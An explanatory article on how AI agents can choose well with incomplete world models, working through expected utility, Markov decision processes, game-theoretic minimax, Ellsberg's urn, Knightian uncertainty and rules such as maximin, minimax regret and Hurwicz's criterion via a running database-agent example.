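# Optimal decisions for AI agents with an incomplete model of the world

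## What an optimal decision is when the world model is complete

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it is uncertain what its actions will lead to. Economists, statisticians and philosophers developed most of the theory in the twentieth century with people in mind, and computer scientists later adopted it as a standard for artificial agents. By that standard, a program that steers a vehicle or manages a database acts well if it picks the action with the best results on average.

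Computing this kind of average requires a world model, meaning the agent's beliefs about the possible states of its environment and the effects of its actions. If the model is complete and correct, there is broad agreement on what "optimal" means. Most agents have models that are uncertain, partial or wrong, and for them there are several competing standards, some of which no agent can meet. It still makes sense to start with the complete case, because these standards are mostly attempts to preserve as much of it as possible.

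### States, actions and expected utility

Suppose a software agent maintains a company's database and has a change to make. It can run the change now, test it first on a copy, or defer to a person. Its model of the database may be right, it may be wrong in some minor way, or it may omit another system that relies on the part the agent is about to change. The table shows how much each result is worth to the company.

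| | Model right | Minor difference | Hidden dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 100 | 60 | −100 |
| Test | 80 | 70 | 0 |
| Defer | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The rows are actions and the columns are states. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) defines a state as a description of the world that leaves no relevant aspect undescribed. An outcome is the result of taking an action in a given state. For example, if the company runs the change when there is a hidden dependency, the outcome is an outage. The numbers are utilities, which measure how good each outcome is for the company.

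The zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so only the relative distances between utilities are meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the usual way to set utilities, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The method is to find, for each outcome, the gamble between the best and worst outcomes that the chooser likes exactly as much. The utility of 40 for Defer therefore means that the company would be equally happy to hand the change to a person or to accept a gamble with a 70% chance of a flawless run and a 30% chance of an outage, since 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40.

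The expected utility of an action is the average of its utilities over the states, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(s) · u(a, s), summed over all states s.

Let q be the probability of a hidden dependency, and split the remaining probability 4 to 1 between "model right" and "minor difference". The expected utilities are then

- Run: 92 − 192q
- Test: 78 − 78q
- Defer: 40

At a known q of 0.05, the expected values of Run, Test and Defer are 82.4, 74.1 and 40, so Run is optimal. Run remains optimal until q reaches about 0.12, Test is best from there to about 0.49, and Defer is best above that. Whether a choice is optimal in this sense depends on the probabilities, so a single outage after the agent runs a change doesn't show that the choice was wrong.

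An agent's probabilities before it sees a piece of evidence are its prior, and its probabilities afterwards are its posterior. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each state by the probability of the evidence in that state, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the agent finds a log warning that appears 60% of the time when there is a hidden dependency and 10% of the time when there isn't. A prior probability of 0.05 for a hidden dependency becomes a posterior of 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.095) = 0.24. Run now has an expected utility of about 45.9 and Test about 59.3, so the agent should test.

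There is a restriction on what may serve as a column. The probabilities of the states must not depend on the action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out with the case of a smoker who wonders whether to quit: "I live to eighty" is a poor choice of state, because smoking changes its probability. "There is an outage tonight" would be a bad column for the same reason. A hidden dependency is there or not whatever the agent does. (Richard Jeffrey's rival version of the theory lifts the restriction by making the probabilities conditional on the act.)

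### Savage's theorem and small worlds

The formula doesn't explain why anyone should average at all, or where the probabilities come from if nobody has counted frequencies. Savage addressed both questions by starting only from preferences over acts. He treated an act as just a list that assigns a consequence to each state, like a row of the table.

He then proposed postulates for a rational person. Such a person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons never run in a circle. If two acts have the same consequence in some states, those states make no difference to the choice between them (the "sure-thing principle"). The value of a consequence does not depend on the state in which it occurs. The person's choice of which of two events to bet on does not depend on the size of the prize. Two further postulates are more technical. The person must prefer at least one thing to another, and the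 states must divide finely enough that any consequence, however bad, can be attached to a small enough set of them without overturning a strict preference.

Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy the postulates ranks acts as if by calculating expected utility, with a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. The theorem describes only the choices, so a person or a trained system can satisfy the postulates without representing these probabilities and utilities internally.

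Many people break the sure-thing principle when they choose between gambles that the economist Maurice Allais devised, and they do not feel irrational for it. Savage broke it too. Binmore (2017) reports in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage revised his answers to Allais once he learned that they were inconsistent. Savage wanted the postulates for finding and correcting such inconsistencies in his own decisions.

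Consistent beliefs can still be wrong, though. Binmore observes that nothing in the formal theory concerns whether the probabilities are accurate. *Rationality of Belief* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2004) describes a graduate student who is certain that he is among the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he updates by Bayes' rule and concludes that his professors are not clever enough to follow him. He may still satisfy every postulate. The database agent could make the same kind of mistake. If its prior is q = 0, its posterior stays at 0 however many warnings the log contains, and it will run every change.

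Savage put a narrower limit on the theory than many of his successors have. An act, as he defined it, covers every contingency. If the agent does not know what a hidden dependency would do to the service, it splits the state in which that dependency exists into further states, one for each possible effect. If one choice leads to another, the agent chooses among whole plans instead of single actions. At the extreme, a person would have to consider every possible policy for the rest of their life and choose one now. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous", because no human being can do anything remotely like it, even when planning a picnic or playing a game of chess. His idealised person also never makes a mistake in logic, and so cannot be unsure of any mathematical statement that a proof could settle.

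Savage meant his theory for "small worlds", simplified situations in which one can list all the possibilities and think each of them through beforehand. He had no general rule for choosing these situations and suspected that the choice depended on judgement and experience. Gilboa and colleagues describe how economists later came to apply the theory to a state space that covers everything relevant. They accept probabilities over a limited set of states, especially if similar problems have come up before. But they object to a prior over everything, because any information that could guide the choice of that prior is already part of the state space.

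A subtler difficulty, which Savage identified, is that each consequence in a small world covers many uncertain outcomes. The 100 for a flawless run is an average over details that the table leaves out. Suppose that completing a change is worth 150 more than failing on days when the accounts are due and 50 more on other days, and that the accounts are due on half of all days. An agent whose model has only one entry for "completes" and one for "fails" can still make consistent choices that reflect the true stakes. But the probability of "accounts due today" that Savage's formula derives from those choices is 0.5 × 150 / 100 = 0.75. The true probability is 0.5, and no inconsistency inside the small world would reveal the error. Savage thought the danger of being misled this way was remote, but he could not find a usable test for it, which he called "ground for caution".

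### Decisions in sequence

On Savage's view, a plan for many steps is still a single act. In artificial intelligence, such a plan is called a policy, a rule that gives an action for every history the agent might have observed. The number of possible policies is a problem. With three actions, and two possible observations after each step, there are 3^1023 deterministic policies for ten steps.

The Markov decision process makes the problem manageable. It consists of

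- a set of states and a set of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s;
- a reward R(s, a) for each step;
- often a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, by which a reward loses weight with each step of delay.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The value function V^π(s) of a policy π is the expected sum of discounted rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows π. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that maximising this value means maximising expected utility, with the sum of rewards as the utility.

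The best achievable value V(s) satisfies the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ].

In words, the value of a state is the highest available total of the immediate reward and the discounted value of wherever the agent lands next. The lecture notes *MDP Basics* state that the equation has exactly one solution, and that a policy is optimal if it always takes an action attaining the maximum. At least one optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, so the agent can ignore plans that depend on history. The solution can be found by starting from any guess for V, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Each pass shrinks the largest possible error by the factor γ.

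The database example shows how the extra steps can change the optimal decision. Suppose the agent faces a new change every day, with q = 0.05 each time and γ = 0.9. Its expected reward is 82.4 for Run, 74.1 for Test and 40 for Defer, as before. Suppose also that running a change with a hidden dependency takes the service down. A day with the service down earns nothing, and the service comes back with probability 0.2 a day. Testing on a copy and deferring never take it down. Starting from a working service, an agent that always runs the change gets a value of about 710. One that always tests gets 74.1 / 0.1 = 741, which is the solution of the Bellman equation. Run is still better if four or fewer days remain, but Test is better from five days on, because the days lost to outages, which the one-day table leaves out, then outweigh Run's higher daily reward.

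*Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that when the agent knows the transition probabilities and rewards, the learning problem reduces to planning, which the agent can do by computing a solution to the Bellman equation.

### Opponents

An opponent, unlike a database, may try to outguess the agent. It is then unclear what probabilities the agent should assign to the opponent's moves, since those moves may depend on what the opponent expects the agent to do. Game theory defines optimal play without these probabilities, at least for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

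In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin at the same time. Anne wins 1 from Bob if the coins show the same face and loses 1 to him if they differ. Any fixed choice is bad for Anne, because if Bob foresees it, he wins every time. She does better with a mixed strategy, a rule that picks among the moves at random with set probabilities. If she plays heads with probability p, she wins 2p − 1 on average if Bob plays heads and 1 − 2p if he plays tails. The smaller of these is highest at p = 1/2, where both are 0, so Anne can guarantee herself an average of 0 by tossing a fair coin, whatever Bob does.

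Bob can hold her to 0 by the same method, and this is no accident of the example. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves there is a number v, the value of the game, such that one player has a mixed strategy that secures at least v on average and the other has one that concedes at most v. In symbols, with x and y for the two mixed strategies and E(x, y) for the first player's expected payoff,

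max over x of min over y of E(x, y) = min over y of max over x of E(x, y) = v.

This is the minimax theorem. The value of a game need not be 0. If Anne wins 2 for a match on heads and everything else stays the same, she does best by playing heads only 40% of the time, which guarantees her an average of 0.2 a round.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one, provided that mixed strategies are allowed. In a two-player zero-sum game, the equilibrium strategies are exactly those that guarantee each player the value of the game. In other games, an equilibrium strategy may not guarantee a player the equilibrium payoff. For example, if two approaching drivers must both keep left or both keep right to avoid a crash, each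 option is an equilibrium, but a driver who keeps left will crash if the other keeps right.

Calling a program for a two-player zero-sum game "game-theoretically optimal" means that it is guaranteed to get at least the value of the game on average against any opponent. It may still win less than it could against a particular opponent. If Bob plays heads 70% of the time, Anne earns an average of 0 by flipping a fair coin, but would earn 0.4 by always playing heads. An expected-utility maximiser who knew how Bob played would always play heads, and could lose on average if Bob changed his habit.

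### What the definitions presuppose

Each of these definitions assumes a complete list of possibilities. If we remove the column for hidden dependencies from the table and keep the 4 to 1 split, Run scores 92, Test 78 and Defer 40. The arithmetic is correct, but it gives no sign that a column is missing. Binmore counts a game as a small world almost by definition, and a game's written rules do list every move and payoff. In actual play, though, if Bob can glimpse Anne's coin before he lays down his own, he has a move that the payoff table omits, and her guarantee of 0 becomes a sure loss of 1.

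Expected utility and the Bellman equation also require known probabilities. An agent that knows only that q is between 0.01 and 0.30 can't calculate a single value for 92 − 192q, and Run is the best action at one end of that range and the worst at the other. To choose, the agent needs another rule or a reason to settle on one value of q. The minimax guarantee doesn't require probabilities for the opponent's moves, but it ignores whatever the agent knows about the opponent.

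The environment also has to stay as it is. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) includes this assumption in its definition of a Markov decision process, which requires the transition probabilities and the distribution of rewards to be stationary, meaning the same at every step. For the database, this means that q is still 0.05 next year, even if other teams connect more undocumented systems in the meantime.

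## Establishing in what way the model is incomplete

A world model can be incomplete in several ways that need different remedies. An agent that is missing a number can often learn it by collecting data, but if its model leaves out a whole kind of outcome, it can collect data for years without noticing. The table distinguishes six cases, mostly using the database agent as the example.

| What the agent lacks | Example | Question to ask |
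|---|---|---|
| Only the outcome (known odds) | A poker program waits for the next card from a well-shuffled deck | Does the mechanism itself fix the probabilities? |
| A number (an unknown parameter in a known family) | Each change has the same chance q of a hidden dependency, independently of the others, but the agent doesn't know q | Would more data of the same kind settle the number? |
| A basis for a single prior | The agent has to change a system unlike any it has worked on | Would well-informed people with the same evidence have to give roughly the same probability? |
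| A true hypothesis | Every hypothesis treats changes as independent, but hidden dependencies come in clusters after staff reorganisations | Do the data contain patterns that would be very unlikely under every hypothesis? |
| The idea of an outcome | The model covers outages, but a change exposes customer records | Can an outsider name an outcome for which the model has no entry? |
| An environment that stays the same under every policy | Other teams learn that the agent tests every change, and stop documenting what they connect | Would the probabilities differ if the agent followed another policy? |

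An agent's model can be incomplete in several of these ways at once. A missing outcome is different from a false hypothesis, though the two are easy to confuse. An agent that treats changes as independent can still describe a cluster of outages, but gives clusters too little probability. An agent with no concept of a data leak can't describe one at all, which economists call unawareness. Adding a "something else" column to the payoff table doesn't fix this, because the agent can't say what each action would be worth in that column.

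### Numbers with and without a basis

The distinction between an unknown parameter and a missing prior depends on how much data the agent has. Suppose it has records of 200 changes, of which 10 had a hidden dependency. If its prior makes all values of q equally likely, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 11/202, about 0.054, that the next change has one. A more optimistic prior, equivalent to eight extra changes without a dependency, gives 11/210, about 0.052, and the agent should run the change under either prior.

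Now suppose the agent has seen only two changes, neither with a dependency. The even prior gives a 1/4 probability that the next change has one, and the optimistic prior gives 1/12. Run is best only when this probability is below about 0.12, so the agent should test under the even prior and run under the optimistic one, and the evidence doesn't determine which prior to use.

Discussions of how a model can be incomplete usually start with two books from 1921. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) distinguished three sources of probabilities. One can calculate the chances of a perfect die without throwing it. The chance that a building will burn has to come from statistics on similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to expand his works can use neither method, because his situation is too unusual to belong to any group of comparable cases, so he relies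 on an estimate. Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that one can measure by calculation or statistics, and reserved "uncertainty" for the kind that one cannot, which is now known as Knightian uncertainty.

Knight thought risk and uncertainty differ by degree, and wrote that there are all gradations between a uniform group of cases and a unique judgement. He also conceded that someone who knows only that an urn contains red and black balls would, if he had to bet, act as if the chances were equal. He thought that in a truly isolated decision, being able to measure the uncertainty makes no difference to how someone acts. The distinction mattered to him because a business can pool measurable risks and turn its losses into a predictable cost, as an insurer does.

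John Maynard Keynes went further in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He argued that some probabilities have no numerical value, and that two probabilities may be impossible to rank or call equal. He imagined three sets of experiments, each supporting a different generalisation. One set has more experiments, another varies the conditions more carefully, and the third supports a broader generalisation. Keynes saw no way to say which generalisation is most probable. He also thought that if the barometer is high but the clouds are black, whether to take an umbrella could be arbitrary and not worth debating.

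He also showed how people can obtain a numerical probability by discarding evidence. In a 1911 English court case, a woman had reached the last 50 in a beauty competition with 12 prizes, but the organiser failed to give her a proper opportunity to attend the final selection. One judge put the average chance of success at about one in four. But she had come first in her district, which improved her chances by an amount nobody could state, and the final choice depended on one man's taste. The same problem arises when a developer gives an agent the average failure rate for all databases, even though this database is known to be unusual.

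### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg published a set of choices that distinguishes known from unknown odds. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, and the bets pay as follows, in dollars.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 100 |
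| D | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The usual choices are A over B and D over C. Give winning a utility of 1 and losing a utility of 0, and let b be the probability of black, so that yellow has probability 2/3 − b. Then

- A over B requires 1/3 > b;
- D over C requires 2/3 > 1/3 + (2/3 − b), which means b > 1/3.

No value of b satisfies both. A different utility scale wouldn't change this, because the bets differ only in the probability of winning. The choices also break Savage's sure-thing principle. A and B pay the same if the ball is yellow, and raising that shared payment from 0 to 100 turns them into C and D.

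If no single probability distribution fits, an agent can represent its belief with a credal set, which is a closed convex set of distributions. Convex means the set contains every weighted average of its members, and closed means it includes its boundary. For the urn, the natural credal set contains every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3 and black a probability from 0 to 2/3. The lowest probability of winning over this set is 1/3 for A, 0 for B, 1/3 for C and 2/3 for D, so an agent that ranks bets by their worst case (maximin expected utility) makes the usual choices.

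Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, found that people's responses to unknown odds are more complicated than the common reading of Ellsberg's choices, which is that unknown odds push people away from expected utility. They reanalysed a 2014 experiment in which 154 people each made 50 investment choices. One of three states had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in an unknown proportion. In each round, participants divided a budget among three securities, one for each state, at prices that varied between rounds. They could avoid the unknown odds entirely by buying equal amounts of the two securities that depended on them. A comparison group of 168 people did the same task knowing that every state had a probability of 1/3.

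For each person, Dembo and colleagues calculated how far the budgets would have to shrink before the choices fitted a given theory. A score of 0.95 means that the person wasted up to 5% of each budget by the standard of that theory. None of the 154 people who didn't know the odds fitted expected utility perfectly, but only 20 of them were perfectly consistent with any stable ranking of the options. They were about as close to expected utility as the people who knew the odds, and the distribution of scores did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.23).

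The results still left room for ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds. Among participants who didn't know the odds, only 28.6% scored above 0.9 for expected utility, while 68.2% did for a broad class of theories that allow several priors. A looser theory always fits at least as well, so Dembo and colleagues also simulated people who chose at random but fitted a single uniform prior as closely as the real participants did. Allowing several priors improved the fit more for the real participants, which suggests that the gain isn't just due to extra flexibility. Scoring people who knew the odds on the looser theory would have been a more direct check, but Dembo and colleagues don't report such a score. The aversion was mild on average but varied a lot. A model that weighs the worst case against the best case fitted 42.9% of the participants better than single-prior theories did, and single-prior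 theories were the better fit for 44.8%.

### Whether Knightian uncertainty is a separate kind

Data on how people choose can't settle whether an agent ought to have a single probability for each event. Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti used betting to argue that it should. On their account, an agent's probability of rain is the price in dollars at which it would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If its prices break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can guarantee that it loses money. For example, an agent that pays 60 cents for a ticket on rain and 60 cents for one on no rain has spent $1.20 to get $1. Philosophers call this a Dutch book. Ramsey added that people are in a sense betting all their lives, since anyone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run. On this view, Knightian uncertainty is just probability with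 little evidence behind it.

The argument works if the agent buys and sells each ticket at the same price. But suppose it buys either ticket at 30 cents or less, sells either at 70 cents or more, and otherwise does nothing. No combination of these trades guarantees a loss, and the prices match a credal set in which the probability of rain runs from 0.3 to 0.7. Keynes had already made a similar point about insurers. In August 1912, Lloyd's of London quoted 60% to insure against Woodrow Wilson winning the American presidency, 30% against Taft and 20% against Roosevelt. Someone who sold equal amounts of all three policies would make 10% of the payout whichever of the three won. An insurer only needs the premium to exceed the risk, so a premium gives an upper limit on the probability.

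An agent sometimes has to choose, as in Ellsberg's bets, and the usual choices there also expose it to a Dutch book if it judges each swap separately. B and C together pay exactly $100 whatever the colour, and so do A and D. An agent that starts with B and C and pays $1 to swap B for A and another $1 to swap C for D ends up with a certain $98. An agent that applies the worst-case rule to everything it holds would refuse the first swap, because it would turn a certain $100 into A and C, which together are worth only $66.67 on average if the urn contains no yellow balls. As Gilboa and colleagues argue, Dutch books exploit agents that mistake an intermediate position for a final outcome, which is an error about their situation, whatever their preferences.

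Gilboa and colleagues also object to the idea that coherence makes a belief reasonable. They compare a coin that has come up heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses with a coin about which nothing is known. A Bayesian who relies on symmetry gives both a 50% chance of heads, though only the first figure rests on evidence. They think it would be irrational for a Martian who knows nothing about wars on Earth to put the probability of a war there at 50%. They also point out that Savage's requirement to rank every pair of acts, unlike his other main postulates, can't give an agent a reason to prefer one act to another.

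A Bayesian can partly answer the coin example by pointing out that the difference in evidence affects how the agent learns, even though it doesn't affect a single bet. With a uniform prior over each coin's bias, one more head would raise the probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3 for the unknown coin, but only to about 0.5005 for the known coin. Gilboa and colleagues respond to this kind of argument by saying that the prior over the larger set of possibilities also needs a justification.

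The betting argument therefore doesn't prove that an agent must have a single probability. But a credal set needs justification too. If the evidence doesn't support q = 0.10, it may not support a range from exactly 0.01 to 0.30 either. In practice, it helps to check whether the best action changes across the priors that the evidence allows. With 200 recorded changes, the database agent's best action is the same under all of these priors, so the dispute doesn't affect what it should do. With two recorded changes, the best action depends on the prior, so the agent needs a rule for choosing without a single prior.

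### When the environment responds to the policy

Some environments respond to how an agent chooses, whereas the colour of a ball doesn't depend on how anyone bets. The standard example is a problem that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one that holds $1,000. If a reliable predictor predicted that the agent would take only the closed box, it has already put $1,000,000 inside. Otherwise, it has left the box empty.

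Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. If we condition the probabilities on the act, taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $11,000. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking one box, which has the higher average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. But the money is already in the box or it isn't, and in either case taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. Causal decision theory recommends taking both for this reason, because it counts only what the act can cause.

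The two theories disagree about what the agent should do once the prediction has been made. Both would recommend committing to take one box if the agent could fix its policy beforehand and the predictor based its prediction on that policy. A computer program can be in a similar situation, since an evaluator can run a copy of it before deciding how much access to give the original.

A policy can change the odds even without a predictor. In the version of the database problem that repeats every day, always testing was worth 741 and always running about 710, with q = 0.05 in both cases. Suppose that other teams stop documenting their systems once they learn that the agent tests everything, and q rises to 0.30. Always testing is then worth only 546. If the teams would keep documenting under a policy of always running, that policy is still worth about 710 and is now the better one, even though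 every probability in the original model was correct when measured.

### What data can and can't reveal

A predictive check compares the data with what would be likely if the model were true. Suppose that an agent makes 50 changes a week and that, under its model, each has an independent 5% chance of a hidden dependency. Over 20 weeks, the agent finds no hidden dependencies in ten of the weeks and five in each of the others. The overall rate is exactly 5%, so checking the average doesn't reveal a problem. But under the model, the probability of a week without any hidden dependencies is 0.95^50, or about 0.077, so the agent should have seen one or two such weeks instead of ten. More data of the same kind won't fix this, because the posterior can only shift among hypotheses in which changes are independent.

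Another check is to fit several different models to the same data and see where their predictions differ. Wide disagreement about a new kind of database suggests that the data aren't enough to determine which prediction is right. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the models may share an assumption or a gap in their data. Testing the model under conditions unlike those that produced the data, such as on another team's systems, also helps. To find out whether the environment responds to the policy, developers can randomly assign different policies to comparable groups of teams and compare the rates of hidden dependencies, as long as the groups don't influence each other.

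All of these checks can miss an outcome that nobody has thought of. If the log records only whether the service stayed up, a change that exposed customer data is logged as a success. The predictive check then compares the model with data that have the same omission, and several models trained on the log will agree with one another. A trial under new conditions helps only if someone notices the leak and adds it to the log.

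Knight allowed for this case when he mentioned events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement. Townsend and colleagues (2024) go further and read his "true uncertainty" as uncertainty about what is possible at all. Statistics can give a partial warning if someone is already recording new kinds of failure as they appear. I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, developed a method for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If six kinds of failure have each appeared once in 1,000 changes, the estimate is 0.6%. The method assumes that the future will resemble the past, and it doesn't estimate how bad the new failure would be.

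## Choosing a rule for a single decision

An agent can use several rules to choose an action when the evidence doesn't determine a single prior, as with the database agent after two recorded changes. Some rules use no probabilities, some use a set of probability distributions, and some put weights on the distributions in the set. These rules can lead to different choices even with only three actions and three states, so saying that an agent acts optimally under uncertainty means little without specifying the rule.

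### Rules without probabilities

Four well-known rules need only the payoff table. One uses regret, the gap between an action's utility in a state and the utility of the best action for that state.

| | Utilities | Lowest | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 100, 60, −100 | −100 | 20 | 140 |
| Test | 80, 70, 0 | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| Defer | 40, 40, 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

The statistician Abraham Wald's maximin rule picks the action with the best worst case:

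max over a of min over s of u(a, s).

In the database example, maximin picks Defer. *Games and Decisions* (Luce and Raiffa, 1957) gives an example that makes some people doubt the rule. One action yields 0 in one state and 100 in another, and a second action yields 1 in both. Maximin picks the second action, and would still pick it if the 1 were 0.00001 and the 100 were a million.

Savage suggested minimax regret in 1951 as an improvement:

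min over a of max over s of [ max over a′ of u(a′, s) − u(a, s) ].

In the example, the sure 1 could fall 99 short of the best action and the gamble only 1 short, so the rule picks the gamble. For the database, the best utilities in the three states are 100, 70 and 40. The regrets are 0, 10 and 140 for Run, 20, 0 and 40 for Test, and 60, 30 and 0 for Defer. The rule picks Test because its largest regret, 40, is the smallest of the three. An agent that may choose at random can keep its average regret at or below 30 in every state by testing with probability 3/4 and deferring with probability 1/4. The statistician Herman Chernoff, whom Luce and Raiffa quote, doubted that differences in utility measure regret. He saw no clear reason why falling from 5 to 3 should be as regrettable as falling from 11 to 9.

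A much older rule, going back to Jacob Bernoulli, treats all n states as equally likely and picks the action with the highest average, (1/n) Σ u(a, s). This rule also picks Test, which has an average of 50. Its justification, the "principle of insufficient reason", is that nothing in the evidence favours one state over another. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls the principle essentially arbitrary, because the agent has no reason to think the states are equally likely either.

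The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between pessimism and optimism in 1951. The designer chooses a weight β between 0 and 1 for the best case, and the agent maximises

β · (highest utility of a) + (1 − β) · (lowest utility of a).

With weight β on the best case, the scores are 200β − 100 for Run, 80β for Test and 40 for Defer. The agent defers if β is below 1/2, tests if it is between 1/2 and 5/6, and runs the change only if it is above 5/6. Luce and Raiffa, who put their weight α on the worst case, so that α is 1 − β, suggest finding the weight from a choice between a bet and a certain payoff. If the company values a bet that pays 1 or 0 at unknown odds the same as a certain 3/8, then β is 3/8 and the agent should defer.

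### Conditions that no rule can meet together

The mathematician John Milnor looked for a way to compare these rules without relying on reactions to single examples. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied them through axioms, and he published the results in 1954. Luce and Raiffa set out his ten conditions. All four rules meet six of them, such as the condition that an action that is better in every state must rank higher. The trouble comes from the other four:

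- adding an action doesn't change how the existing actions rank;
- adding the same amount to every action's utility in one state doesn't change the ranking;
- listing a state twice, with the same utilities, doesn't change the ranking;
- if two actions are equally good, tossing a coin between them is at least as good as either.

Minimax regret violates the condition about added actions. Suppose the database agent can also shut the service down and trace every connected system, with utilities of −50, −50 and 90 in the three states. This raises the best utility when there is a hidden dependency from 40 to 90, so the regrets of Run, Test and Defer in that state rise to 190, 90 and 50. The largest regret is now 190 for Run, 90 for Test, 60 for Defer and 150 for the shutdown. Adding the shutdown therefore changes the agent's choice from Test to Defer, even though the agent doesn't choose the shutdown.

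Sometimes a new option is a good reason to switch. Luce and Raiffa describe a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who orders salmon, then changes to steak when he hears that the kitchen also serves snails and frog's legs. He dislikes both, but he thinks that only good restaurants offer them. The shutdown option, in contrast, gives the agent no information about the database. Calculating regret for only two actions at a time would remove the influence of a third, but the comparisons can then form a cycle. If three actions yield (10, 5, 1), (0, 10, 4) and (5, 2, 10) across three possible states, the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first.

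Maximin breaks the condition about adding an amount in one state. If an insurer pays the company 100 whenever there is a hidden dependency, whatever the agent does, the lowest utilities become 0 for Run, 70 for Test and 40 for Defer, so the agent switches from Defer to Test. Hurwicz's rule can cause the same kind of switch. The statistician Herman Rubin argued against such switches. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent faces its real problem or one in which its action makes no difference. The agent's choice matters only in the real problem, so it should choose as if it were certain to face that problem. A cautious agent might object that the insurance changes which state is worst, and therefore which state it should guard against.

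Equal weights fail when someone lists a state twice. If the table has separate columns for hidden dependencies in billing and in reporting, with the same utilities in both, the averages become −10 for Run, 37.5 for Test and 40 for Defer. The agent now defers instead of testing, although only the description of the problem has changed.

The coin-toss condition rules out Hurwicz's rule, except in its fully pessimistic form. Luce and Raiffa use two actions that yield 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0. With β = 3/4, each scores 3/4. A fair coin toss between them yields 1/2, 1/2, 0 on average and scores only 3/8. The toss always leads to one of the two best actions, yet the rule ranks it far below both. Luce and Raiffa imagine Hurwicz replying that an optimist enjoys looking forward to a large prize, and that the coin toss reduces that prospect. They find this defence weak, and it is hard to see how it would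 apply to a database agent.

No rule can avoid the conflict. For example, suppose one action pays 2 and 6 in two states, and another pays 8 and 0. If the names of the states and the presence of other actions make no difference, swapping an action's payoffs between states can't change its rank, so the second action is as good as one that pays 0 and 8. Subtracting 6 from the second-state payoffs of (2, 6) and (0, 8) leaves (2, 0) and (0, 2), which differ only in order. The agent must therefore be indifferent between the original actions, which both add up to 8. Repeating these steps shows that any two actions with the same total must tie, and that an action with a higher total must win because it is better in every state than some action that ties with the other. The only rule left is to weight every state equally, which fails when a state is listed twice.

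Designers therefore have to decide which condition to give up. *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of TU Delft lecture slides, gives no importance to the condition about listing a state twice and favours equal weights. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains a result of Hurwicz's, later improved with Kenneth Arrow, that only the best and worst cases can matter if that condition is kept. For example, Test has payoffs of 80, 70 and 0. One variant of Test has payoffs of 80, 80 and 0, and a second has 80, 0 and 0. Each variant has only two distinct payoffs, so merging states with the same payoff and ignoring the states' names makes the variants equally good. Test is no better than the first variant and at least as good as the second, so it must tie with both, and its payoff of 70 doesn't affect its ranking.

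This conclusion is uncomfortable because (80, 80, 0) is never worse than (80, 0, 0) and is better in one state. If the agent must prefer any action that is never worse and sometimes better, the assumptions contradict one another. Luce and Raiffa give a more extreme case with 100 states. One action yields 0 in the first state and 1 in the other 99, and a second yields 1 in the first state and 0 in the others. Hurwicz's rule ranks them equally. Most people would take the first action, but a defender of the rule can answer that they are assuming the true state is more likely to be among the 99, which a completely ignorant agent has no grounds to assume.

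### Nature as an opponent

Maximin resembles the minimax solution of a zero-sum game, and Wald analysed statistical decisions in these terms. The agent chooses an action, perhaps at random, and an imaginary opponent called Nature chooses a probability distribution over the states to make the agent's expected utility as low as possible. By the minimax theorem, the highest expected utility the agent can guarantee equals the lowest that Nature can hold it to. A least favourable prior is a distribution that holds the agent to this value even if the agent knows the distribution and responds optimally. For the database, the value is 40, and any prior that makes Defer the best action is least favourable, including one that makes a hidden dependency certain.

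Luce and Raiffa think the comparison with a zero-sum game is often misleading. In a real zero-sum game, each player has reason to expect the other to play cautiously, because caution protects the other player too. A database gains nothing from an outage, so the agent has no such reason to expect the least favourable prior. They add that the rule may still be wise where caution makes sense.

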